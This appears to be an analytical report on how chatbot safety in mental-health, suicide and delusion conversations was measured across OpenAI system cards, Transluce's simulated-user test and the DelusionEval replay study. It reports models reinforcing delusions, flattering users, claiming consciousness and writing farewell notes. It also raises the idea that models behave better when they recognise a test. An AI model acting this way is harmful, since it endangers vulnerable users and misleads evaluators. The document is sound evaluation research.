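In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the 27% and 92% figures, OpenAI explained that it had built the test around cases "in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses" and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI created the test after the August version had launched and then ran that version on it. Because the 27% comes from a rerun, it is less affected by cases the August model had failed by chance, but it still fully reflects the weaknesses peculiar to that model.

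For a second measurement in the same announcement, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the October version and earlier models. They found that the October version gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in the mental-health conversations, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

The clinicians and the automated test used different baselines, but their results can still be checked against each other. If both had measured the same thing, the October version's 8% failure rate on mental health and the 39% reduction would put GPT-4o's failure rate at about 13% (8% ÷ (1 − 0.39)).

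| Kind of conversation | August GPT-5, automated failure rate | October GPT-5, automated failure rate | Clinicians' reduction from GPT-4o | Implied failure rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusion | 73% | 8% | 39% | 13% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 52% | 19% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 42% | 5% |

The self-harm row is plausible. The other two would make the August GPT-5 more than five times as bad as GPT-4o with delusions and nearly ten times as bad with emotional reliance. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy in that model. OpenAI had also only just created the tests for those two rows, whereas it already had self-harm tests when the August version launched. The selection of test cases probably explains much of the mismatch.

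Different standards of judgment may explain some of the remaining difference. If the clinicians objected to omissions that OpenAI's policy allows, they would have found more failures in both models and a smaller percentage reduction.

The clinicians' figures may also understate the improvement, because the clinicians often disagreed with each other. They agreed 71–77% of the time, which is about what one would expect if each verdict were right 85% of the time. At that accuracy, a true fall from 40% to 10% (a 75% reduction) would be measured as a fall from 43% to 22% (a 49% reduction).

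The 39% reduction is also imprecise. It comes from 677 replies, and OpenAI published neither the underlying failure rates nor how many replies came from each model, so the margin of error has to be estimated from assumptions. If half the replies were GPT-4o's and the clinicians objected to 40% of those, the plausible range for the reduction is about 23% to 51%. If they objected to only 10%, the range includes no improvement.

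Selection cannot explain the whole difference between the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. If the October version had scored higher merely because it differed from the August one, other models that differed from the August version should have scored nearly as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that the October version scored 94% on the mental-health test. GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons before it answers, scored only 47%, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 68%. The October update therefore very likely made a large difference in the sort of conversation that the test contains, but the 65-point difference does not show how much the update affected conversations that OpenAI did not select.

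### The same two models, scored twice

OpenAI's November table also includes the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, so readers can see the same comparison made twice, which is rarely possible.

| Test | October table, August to October version | Gain in points | November table, August to October version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 to 0.933 | 5.9 | 0.893 to 0.893 | 0 |
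| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 to 0.890 | 8.5 | 0.858 to 0.943 | 8.5 |
| Mental health | 0.273 to 0.926 | 65.3 | 0.251 to 0.944 | 69.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 46.9 | 0.688 to 0.986 | 29.8 |

On the test about instructions for self-harm, both versions scored 5.3 points higher in the later table, so the improvement between versions stayed the same. We would expect this if the test became slightly easier or the judge slightly more lenient. On the test about intent, the older version's score rose and the newer one's fell, eliminating the improvement. On emotional reliance, the August version gained 18 points without any announced change to the model. That gain is about four times the usual 95% margin for chance variation with about 1,000 conversations per run.

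OpenAI did not explain these differences in November. It had warned in October that the two new tests "may evolve" and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. By November it had also reorganised the wider test set, replacing two hate categories with one. For self-harm, OpenAI had published two different sets of figures on the same day in October. Its announcement reported a rise from 77% to 91%, which matches neither self-harm row in the accompanying card.

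Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy because OpenAI keeps the tests private. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a blog post about the November document, Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" on what the tests cover beyond their category names.

The November table also shows a newer model doing worse. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health, down from 0.944 for the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. On a test of about 1,000 conversations, a change that large would almost never happen by chance. Failures on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. GPT-5.1 Instant was still far better than the August model on both tests.

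OpenAI added that early measurements with real users had shown a slight difference in the opposite direction on mental health, with low statistical confidence. Both results could be right. The test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies by past models. They therefore measure whether a model can correct a conversation that has already gone wrong. Most users never need this, but a person months into a delusion might.

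### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI kept changing the tests over the following year.

| Date | Release | Change in the self-harm and mental-health tests |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | One self-harm score replaces two |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Simulated users replace fixed conversations for mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI adds a simulated-user test for self-harm |
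| August 2026 | GPT-5.6, August versions | OpenAI tests at the lowest reasoning setting and adds tests for users under 18 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Safe completion rate" replaces "not unsafe" as the measure, and OpenAI adds tests of hidden self-harm intent |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | A test called MentalHealthBench appears |

In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a mental health score of 0.995 for GPT-5.2 Instant, up from 0.883 for GPT-5.1 Instant. All of the mental health and emotional reliance scores it gives for GPT-5.1 Instant match those published in November to three decimal places, so OpenAI probably copied them. If so, a change of judge between November and December could account for part of the rise.

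When OpenAI switched to simulated users in March, it also changed what it counts. The older tests scored only the last reply in each conversation, while the new ones measure the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy. With ten replies per conversation, a score of 0.90 would mean that about 65% of conversations contain at least one failure if failures are spread randomly across replies. If every reply fails in some conversations and none fail in the rest, only 10% of conversations are affected. OpenAI does not publish the share of conversations with a failure, which is the number closest to a user's experience.

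Another jump in scores probably came from a correction to the judge. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936 on self-harm prompts that include an image, down from 0.976 for GPT-5 Thinking. In December, it found that the judge had marked some acceptable replies on this test as unsafe, and it promised a fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, lists a score of 0.987 for GPT-5.1 Thinking on the image test, so the regression reported in November may never have existed.

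The older self-harm test, with fixed conversations, survived all these changes at least until August 2026. OpenAI put several models through it more than once:

| Model | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.836 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.936 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | | 0.878 | 0.844 |

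GPT-5.1 Instant's measured failure rate more than doubled in five months, from 7.5% to 16.4%, after newer models had replaced it. The measured improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 also grew, from 1.3 points in December to 4.9 in March and 10 in May. OpenAI's standard caution that values may "vary slightly" from those at launch understates this roughly eightfold change.

Comparisons within each column are sounder, and they do not show steady progress. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both scored below GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in May. The simulated-user test gave the same order, with scores of 0.976, 0.924 and 0.913. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on both kinds of test, but reported no increase in bad replies about self-harm in its trials with real users.

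The Instant models' results for delusion and mania were much steadier. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.818 on the simulated-user test in May, and every later Instant model in that table scored at least 0.999.

The slower models had a rougher year. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, the simulated-user scores were as follows:

| Model | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.904 |
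| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.856 |

By these figures, OpenAI's July 2026 flagship handled self-harm less safely than its November 2025 counterpart. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.947, better than Sol.

The decline may come partly from the test. All the simulated-user scores for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 in the July table match those from March to three decimal places. Simulated conversations differ on every run, so OpenAI must have reused the March results. If it made the simulated users or the judge stricter after March, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 faced a harder test than the three earlier models. Something similar did happen with the faster models, where GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score fell from 0.924 in May to 0.816 in August with no new model involved. That drop of 10.8 points is almost the same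 as the apparent 10.9-point fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The match may be a coincidence, and a harsher self-harm test would not explain GPT-5.5's poor mental-health score, but the July table is still weak evidence of a decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, provides a better comparison, covering three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the simulated-user self-harm test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839 at launch, 0.852 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in ChatGPT, scored 0.901. OpenAI found the drop from the June version statistically significant, though it again saw no increase in bad replies in trials with real users. Sol's score of 0.901 in August can't be compared with its 0.856 in July, because OpenAI had released a different version of the model and switched to testing at the lowest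 reasoning setting, which most ChatGPT users get.

The GPT-5.6 update replaced one test condition with a more realistic one, so the results can no longer be compared with July's. OpenAI also stated more firmly than before that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because "policies, graders [judge models], datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time".

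In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the company's safety tests. The new measure, safe completion rate, covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI also added conversations in which no single message reveals that a user means to harm themselves, and tested them with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several chats. Astra did significantly better than its predecessors on these conversations. Such gains would matter because most models in Mpathic's test handled indirect signs of risk poorly. OpenAI's accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the higher scores do not come simply from refusing more.

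OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October, lists MentalHealthBench alongside the simulated-user tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also lists both.

### Training towards the policy that the test scores

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. It uses these guides both to train its models and to measure their performance. A model trained this way should score well whether or not the guides are right about what helps people.

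A developer can reasonably defend training and testing a model against the same standards, since both should reflect what it wants from the model. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions, and more than 170 clinicians supported the work, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. If their guide describes good care, a model that learns to follow it has improved.

The model and the judge could end up missing the same problems. OpenAI's main measure records only whether a reply contains something its policy forbids. A model could learn to avoid every forbidden statement and still never ask a sleepless user how long he has been awake. DistressBench found roughly this pattern across 25 models, which scored high on avoiding harmful suggestions and low on taking steps to reduce distress.

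How close the test cases are to the training examples also matters. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI disclosed that its tests of malicious hidden instructions came from the same data as the training examples, and so could not show how the model would cope with new attacks. It gave no such information about the mental-health tests. For Astra, OpenAI used a stronger test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that had not been used in training. The equivalent for mental health would be simulated users written by clinicians who had never seen OpenAI's guides.

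Tests by outsiders partly fill this gap. GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed delusions in the study by Aquilina and colleagues, who wrote their own criteria and simulated users. The effects of OpenAI's training therefore seem to carry over to other people's tests, at least for delusions.

### When to replace a test

Using the same test for years makes models easy to compare, but only until they all pass it. If an older model scores 0.995 and a newer one 1.000, the test can barely measure further progress. OpenAI gave this reason for introducing simulated users, and an earlier set of standard tests had already become too easy. Fixed conversations are also limited because the tested model writes only the last reply. With a simulated user, the model writes every reply, so its earlier answers affect the rest of the conversation.

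The replacement test still had a ceiling problem for delusion and mania. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on the old mental-health test and 1.000 on the new one when OpenAI first published it. GPT-5.2 Thinking, however, was still below the ceiling on the old test, with a score of 0.915.

Some developers keep a test but remove the easy cases, which lowers scores even if the models haven't changed. Suppose every model passes the same 700 of 1,000 cases, and the developer removes those 700. A model that fails 30 cases scores 97% on the full set but 90% on the remaining 300. OpenAI did this with a jailbreak test in December 2025, removing the examples on which all its models, "including older 4o", were consistently safe.

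A developer can change its tests and still keep results comparable over time. It can run the old and new tests side by side for a few releases, and it can run older models through the new test. OpenAI has retested earlier models, usually two or three recent ones, but it dropped the fixed mental-health conversations as soon as it introduced the simulated users.

### Whether any chain reaches back to 2024

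Some adjacent releases can be compared with reasonable confidence. The November 2025 table covers GPT-5 Instant from August to October and GPT-5.1 Instant. The May 2026 table runs from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, and the August table from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6. Each later table shares at least one model with the table before it, but adding up the gains across tables may mislead.

Adding score changes from different tables would be misleading, because a point in one table is not equivalent to a point in another. The difference between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant is 1.3 points or 10, depending on which month's table is used. The overlapping tables can still show roughly whether performance improved or declined. Handling of delusion and mania improved sharply between August and December 2025 and has since stayed high in the Instant models. Handling of self-harm also improved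 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, then slipped, recovered with the June 2026 update and slipped again with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model in these tables is OpenAI's, so the scores cannot be used to compare ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini.

The chain of comparisons stops in August 2025. None of OpenAI's tables from October 2025 to August 2026 includes GPT-4o. The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 names GPT-4o as the model that GPT-5's main version replaced, so a self-harm comparison between GPT-4o and later models would have to start with that card and span every later change to the test. Delusion and mania can't be compared this way because OpenAI had not yet created its test for them.

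The clinicians' comparison is therefore the only direct link to GPT-4o. It compares GPT-4o with a model from October 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. OpenAI did not specify which version of GPT-4o the clinicians judged. If it was the version then in ChatGPT, it dated from 2025, and the 39% reduction may not apply to the versions from late 2024.

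OpenAI could supply the missing comparison by running the November 2024 version of GPT-4o through its current tests. It still had GPT-4o results in December 2025, when it used them to filter the jailbreak test. Outside researchers can also run that version until 14 January 2027, but only on their own tests.

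## The same simulated users tested on models from 2024 to 2026

In August 2026, Transluce published the comparison missing from OpenAI's tables. It tested GPT-4o and models released as late as July 2026 with the same 157 simulated users and the same judges. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania far less often than GPT-4o did, and they almost never encouraged suicide. Most would still help with some requests a suicidal person might make, such as writing a farewell note.

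### How Transluce built the test

Each simulated user is a language model instructed to play a written profile, or persona. The simulated user and the tested model exchange about 20 messages, and then the simulated user starts a new conversation with the next model, using the same profile.

Bentley and colleagues report that clinicians wrote the first ten user profiles for the VERA-MH test. Each profile includes an age, a gender, an ethnicity, symptoms, one of four levels of suicide risk, and a level of disclosure. One high-risk user may state the danger outright, while another only hints at it. Many of Transluce's 157 profiles are deliberately difficult edge cases.

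Simulated users based on textbook profiles can sound like case studies, so Transluce also used patterns from real conversations to make its users more realistic. According to Axios (2026), the companies scanned one week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the chats themselves. Transluce has also released MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

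A week of chats is too short to show how a delusion grows over several months. The patterns came only from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the simulated users may be less like people who use Gemini or DeepSeek. Transluce also used data about real traffic both to improve the simulated users and to check them. If a researcher adjusts simulated users until their messages are as long as real ones, the matching lengths are little evidence that the simulated users react to a good reply as a person would.

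The working group that helped define the 14 behaviours included experts from the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are more exploratory.

Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users using human labelling, automated diagnostics and the traffic data. It has released the profiles, the scoring criteria and more than 50,000 transcripts in a dataset called SimMH-Chat, so readers can check the rates against the conversations behind them. The dataset also contains over a million judging results, or about 20 per transcript, which is more than one for each behaviour. This suggests that the judges checked some behaviours more than once or in several parts.

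### Delusions and mania

The clearest improvement is in how models respond to delusions and mania. Transluce gives percentages for these responses and describes the other changes in words.

| Behaviour | Older models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 69–82% of conversations (GPT-4o, Opus 4, Gemini 2.5) | About 2–36%, depending on the model |
| Endorsing or facilitating suicide | More common | Almost no instances |
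| Helping the user reach human support | Less common | Significantly more common |
| Mixing help and harm in one reply | Harm more often came with no safety message | Increasingly common |

Even the worst of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about half as often as the best of the three older ones. But the newest models also differ greatly from each other, so for someone with a delusion, which new model they use matters nearly as much as whether the model is new. The best and worst new models are 34 points apart, slightly more than the 33 points between the worst new model and the best older one.

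These are percentages of conversations, which makes them look worse than percentages of replies. A conversation of 20 messages contains ten replies by the model. If each reply has the same independent chance q of reinforcing the delusion, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

A failure rate of 36% of conversations then requires a q of only 4.4%, and a rate of 75% requires a q of 13%. This helps to reconcile Transluce's results with those of Aquilina and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns. A model that failed in 5% of its replies would fail at least once in about 40% of ten-reply conversations if its failures were independent. The true figure would be lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations.

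Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between old and new, even after allowing for the resemblance between conversations with the same simulated user. Statisticians make that allowance by reducing the sample size:

effective sample = number of conversations ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of conversations with each simulated user, and r measures how alike those conversations are, from 0 to 1. If m is 4, r is 0.5 and half of each model's roughly 650 conversations involved delusion or mania, the effective sample is 325 ÷ 2.5, or 130 conversations per model. The 33-point gap between 69% and 36% would then have a margin of error of only about 12 points.

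Judge errors are an equally poor explanation, because a judge that raised many false alarms could not have given any model a rate as low as 2%.

### What GPT-4o shows on its own

Of the three older models in this comparison, only GPT-4o dates from 2024. Transluce tested it through the API, so the result is almost certainly for one of the 2024 versions.

The published ranges show the minimum improvement over two years. GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of conversations. The rate was at least 33 percentage points lower for the worst of the newest models and at least 67 points lower for the best.

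The ranges also help with the problem of the starting year. All three older models scored within 13 points of each other, so Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 were at most 13 points worse than GPT-4o. On these conversations, most of the safety problem already existed in 2024, although the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 may have been worse.

This result covers only one 2024 model from one company. The comparison does not name Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5, so it covers little more than a year for Anthropic and Google. Claude could have become worse between 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 and then recovered. Aquilina and colleagues provide some further evidence about 2024. Their study included Llama-3.3-70B, released that December, which confirmed delusions far more often than GPT-5.5. That fits the same trend, though it compares a Meta model with an OpenAI one.

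Researchers can use SimMH-Chat to compare the years more exactly. For each simulated user i, they can take the new model's failure rate and subtract the 2024 model's rate with the same user, then average the differences over all N users:

average change = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (new rateᵢ − old rateᵢ)

Testing the models on the same simulated users removes the effect of some users being harder than others. Repeating the calculation with a 2025 model as the baseline would show how much of the change came before 2025 and how much after.

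Transluce could not test the older models inside the consumer apps, where they may have behaved differently, so these results do not reconstruct what people experienced in the cases of suicide and psychosis that made those models notorious. For newer models, it found that the apps were generally no safer than the API, apart from their crisis banners.

### Suicide

Transluce found almost no instances of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Axios describes the leading models as far less likely than earlier versions to encourage it explicitly. The size of this improvement depends on how often GPT-4o did so. The description would fit a fall to almost nothing from either 40% or 5%, but a fall from 40% would mean a much greater change for users.

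A model with no failures in 200 conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.5%. Pooling the results of ten such models would lower the limit for the group only to about 0.15%. Even that rate could affect many people if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

The newer models also did more to connect users with human support. This does not contradict the DistressBench results Nix reported, because a model can refer people more often than GPT-4o did and still omit the service a clinician would have chosen.

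Transluce's evaluation covers suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, so its results do not establish how models handle self-harm without suicidal intent. A model that has learned to react when someone mentions dying may not react when someone describes injuring themselves as a way to cope.

### Requests that look like ordinary tasks

Transluce found that many of the newer models' remaining failures arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. When a user writes that they want to die, the model usually expresses concern and gives a crisis line. But if the same user asks for a short story, the model may concentrate on writing a good one, even when the details suggest that the story is about the user's own death.

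Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". She also said that while she was working on the research, a friend showed her fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's suicide. In it, Claude had predicted how Schwettmann might react.

Training has done less to change this behaviour because stories about suicide are a normal part of literature, and a model that refused them all would fail many novelists. The developer has to teach the model to connect a harmless-looking request with something the user wrote several messages earlier. Encouraging suicide is easier to train against because it is almost never acceptable, so a model can avoid it everywhere without losing anything useful.

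It is also uncertain whether all of this writing is harmful, and Transluce calls it a grey area. Putting despair into a story might help one person step back from it but help another rehearse a plan. Clinical research offers less guidance on such writing than on encouragement or information about methods.

Farewell notes are a clearer problem, though a smaller one in Transluce's results. The few remaining cases of newer models giving practical help with preparations for death tend to involve writing tasks such as these notes. Axios reports that most models were too willing to help with them. Both descriptions can be true, because "few" refers to conversations and "most" refers to models. If ten of twelve models each wrote two such notes in 650 conversations, most models would have failed, but in only 0.3% of their conversations.

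Models also still have difficulty with role play about suicide. Once a model has agreed to a fictional scene, staying in character can mean voicing hopelessness or approving of a character's death. To respond safely, the model may have to drop the role and speak to the user directly.

Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support but then provide the story or the note, or express concern but then add to the delusion. Older models more often produced the harmful material with no safety message.

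This can happen even while the total number of harmful replies falls. Here is an invented example, with 100 conversations for each model:

| Outcome | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no help | 60 | 5 |
| Harm and help together | 10 | 15 |
| No harm | 30 | 80 |

The number of harmful conversations falls from 70 to 20, but the share of them that also contain help rises from 14% to 75%. The newer model is clearly safer overall, but its 15 conversations with both harm and help would raise its referral rate, and someone who looked only at that rate would count them as successes. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, so researchers can use its data to count how often a referral came with something harmful.

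A mixed reply is probably better than a purely harmful one, since some people will call the number. But a person who asked for a farewell note has received it and may have no reason to read the rest.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Transluce tested models from eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes Grok), Thinking Machines, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The announcement summarises findings for only some of the models, and the three it names in the 69–82% range come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 2–36% range therefore may not hold for every chatbot on the market. Transluce lists rates for individual models in an interactive report.

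Other tests suggest that progress has been less even outside those three companies. Weilnhammer and colleagues rated Grok 4 the worst of nine chatbots, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok encouraged a simulated patient's suicide in another study from April 2026. Meta's Llama models often confirmed delusions in the study by Aquilina and colleagues, but its newer Muse Spark 1.2 came first on DistressBench.

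DeepSeek and Moonshot release models whose weights anyone can download, so other businesses can build products on an old version for as long as they like. A better release from the developer doesn't help the users of those products. OpenAI, by contrast, can move everyone in ChatGPT to a new model in a day.

### What the fixed profiles solve

Transluce tested models from the whole two-year span with the same profiles, criteria and judges. Its results for GPT-4o and a 2026 model therefore cannot differ because the test became easier, which is possible when comparing two of OpenAI's system cards.

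Each simulated user has a fixed profile, but its messages depend on the model's replies. If a model praises the user's theory in its first reply, the user may return with a grander version, whereas if the model asks about sleep, the conversation may turn to sleep. By the tenth message, two models can be dealing with quite different situations, so a large difference between them may come from a small difference in how they began.

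The choice of cases could still distort the comparison, as it did in OpenAI's tests. Profiles based on GPT-4o's well-known failures would favour newer models, while profiles based on newer models' remaining faults would understate progress.

The results may understate progress on the seven exploratory behaviours, which include suicide-related creative writing. Transluce noticed these behaviours during the evaluation, when the newest models had largely stopped the more obvious kinds of harm, and creative writing may stand out because it remained. Transluce scored its models for all 14 behaviours, so a researcher can check whether GPT-4o wrote these stories just as readily. If it did, developers have not fixed an old problem, but if it wrote them less readily, newer models have become worse in this respect.

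### How simulated users differ from people

A language model playing someone in crisis may write in full sentences, explain its symptoms clearly and accept good advice at once, while a real person may type three words, ignore a question and come back angry an hour later. If simulated users are too clear about their distress, the test will overstate the safety of newer models in particular, because they have improved most at recognising obvious crises. Transluce's edge cases reduce this problem but do not remove it.

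Other differences could make every model look worse. A simulated user told to seek agreement may press for it harder than most people would. Many of the profiles are also difficult cases, so a rate of 36% in the test does not mean that the model reinforces 36% of delusions in ordinary use. The gap between two models is more reliable than either model's rate.

Another weakness is that Transluce's test conversations run to only about 20 messages. The psychologist Schlosser, discussing Mpathic's test with Axios, said that the quality of chatbots' advice tends to fall in long conversations, and a test this short will miss much of that decline. Transluce has therefore underestimated the progress if newer models hold up better over long conversations, and overestimated it if they only start better. *DelusionEval* (2026) comes closer to long conversations by replaying the real transcripts of 18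 users, though in a replay the user cannot respond to the new model.

A model might also recognise a simulated user as part of a test and behave more carefully than it would with a person. If newer models are better at noticing simulated users, this would improve their results more. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 69% or more to 2%, but it could account for some of it.

Researchers can test dozens of chatbots with the same simulated user, at the same point in the same crisis, without putting anyone in danger, which no study of real people could do.

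### Access and independence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed legal agreements with Transluce and gave it privileged access to study how their apps differ from their APIs. Few outside evaluators can make that comparison. But an evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and such agreements can let a company review findings or restrict what the evaluator discloses.

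Transluce has published a template of the agreements and a detailed disclosure that follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for reporting the conditions of an evaluation. On its *Research* page, Transluce describes itself as an independent nonprofit and links to its independence policy. It says on a fundraising page that developers have used its systems to align frontier models such as Claude 4, so it has helped to improve the products of a company whose models it now evaluates.

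The results show no obvious favouritism towards that company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is one of the three models that reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of conversations. Most models were also too willing to help with farewell notes. OpenAI nevertheless told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports help it find where its safeguards need work.

The released transcripts are a stronger protection than any policy, because an outside clinician could read them and show whether the judges had been lenient with one company's models. Readers cannot tell from the transcripts whether an agreement kept something out of the evaluation, so the template and the disclosure also matter.

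Schwettmann said that Transluce also planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. Publishing everything makes the test harder to reuse, because developers can now train their models on conversations with the same 157 simulated users, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. A model released after August 2026 might score well because it has learned how to answer those particular users. To compare such models fairly, Transluce would need new profiles that developers have not seen, and it would have to run GPT-4o on them before OpenAI shuts down the model's last 2024 versions in January 2027.

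## Real delusional conversations replayed to older and newer models

*DelusionEval*, an August 2026 paper from a Stanford-led team, uses conversations with real users, unlike Transluce's tests, which simulated them. The researchers took conversations in which 18 people had developed delusions, mostly while talking to GPT-4o, and had 16 models from 2024 to 2026 write replies at the same points. GPT-5.4 confirmed delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, but some recent models from other companies did worse than GPT-4o.

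### Where the conversations came from

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues had already collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some had answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is identified, it is GPT-4o in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in 11.8%.

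Nine of the 19 people worked on pseudoscientific theories with the chatbot, such as a method of travelling faster than light. All 19 treated it as a being rather than a tool. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

To build the test, the researchers cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. They looked for 16 chatbot behaviours:

- five kinds of sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have historic importance
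- four kinds of delusional behaviour, such as confirming a delusion or claiming to be conscious
- three ways of claiming a relationship, such as expressing romantic interest
- two ways of facilitating harm (self-harm and violence) and two of discouraging it

For each behaviour, the researchers started with the tenth of windows in which it was most frequent, and went further down the list when the behaviour was rare. Eight team members then read the candidates and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This left 677 windows from 589 conversation histories, because some histories were used for more than one behaviour.

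### How a replay works

Suppose that a window contains ten messages from a user and ten replies from GPT-4o, and the researchers want to test GPT-5.4.

1. They give GPT-5.4 the user's first message, and it writes a reply.
2. A judge model reads the conversation so far and scores the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. A score above a set threshold counts as a case of that behaviour.
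3. The researchers discard the reply. They put GPT-4o's original reply in its place, add the user's second message and ask GPT-5.4 to answer that.
4. They continue in this way to the end of the window.

GPT-5.4's rate for a behaviour is the share of its replies in which the judge found that behaviour, across all the windows chosen for it.

GPT-5.4's replies don't affect what the user says next, because the user's next message is already in the transcript and responds to GPT-4o. Every model therefore answers identical text, which isn't possible in a test with simulated users. But a good early reply can't improve the rest of the conversation. If GPT-5.4 asks a sleepless user about his sleep, for example, his next message still responds to GPT-4o, which has just compared him to Einstein.

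Anthropic uses the same technique, which it calls "prefilling", and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. The model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Like OpenAI's fixed conversations, a replay therefore measures whether a model can recover from bad replies.

Replay can also make a model look better than it is. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, got models to push back against a simulated user's delusional claims partway through a conversation, but within a few turns they were agreeing again. A replay would record the pushback as a success and miss the return to agreement. Luthra's experiments were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

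DelusionEval used GPT-5.1 as its judge. The 77.9% accuracy that the paper gives for its scoring method comes from an earlier judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which Moore and colleagues had compared with the majority verdict of three human raters on 560 messages. Gemini raised 116 false alarms and missed only 8 real cases, partly because half of the messages were ones it had already flagged. On the behaviours in DelusionEval, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 79.8% of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement was 0.51, slightly below Gemini's 0.56.

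### OpenAI's models from April 2024 to March 2026

DelusionEval includes only two models from 2024, both from OpenAI. The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour. Lower is better for the first five rows, and higher for the last three.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour overall | 32.3% | 50.3% | about 49% | 15.6% |
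| Confirming a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Claiming feelings or consciousness | 18.1% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 13.9% |
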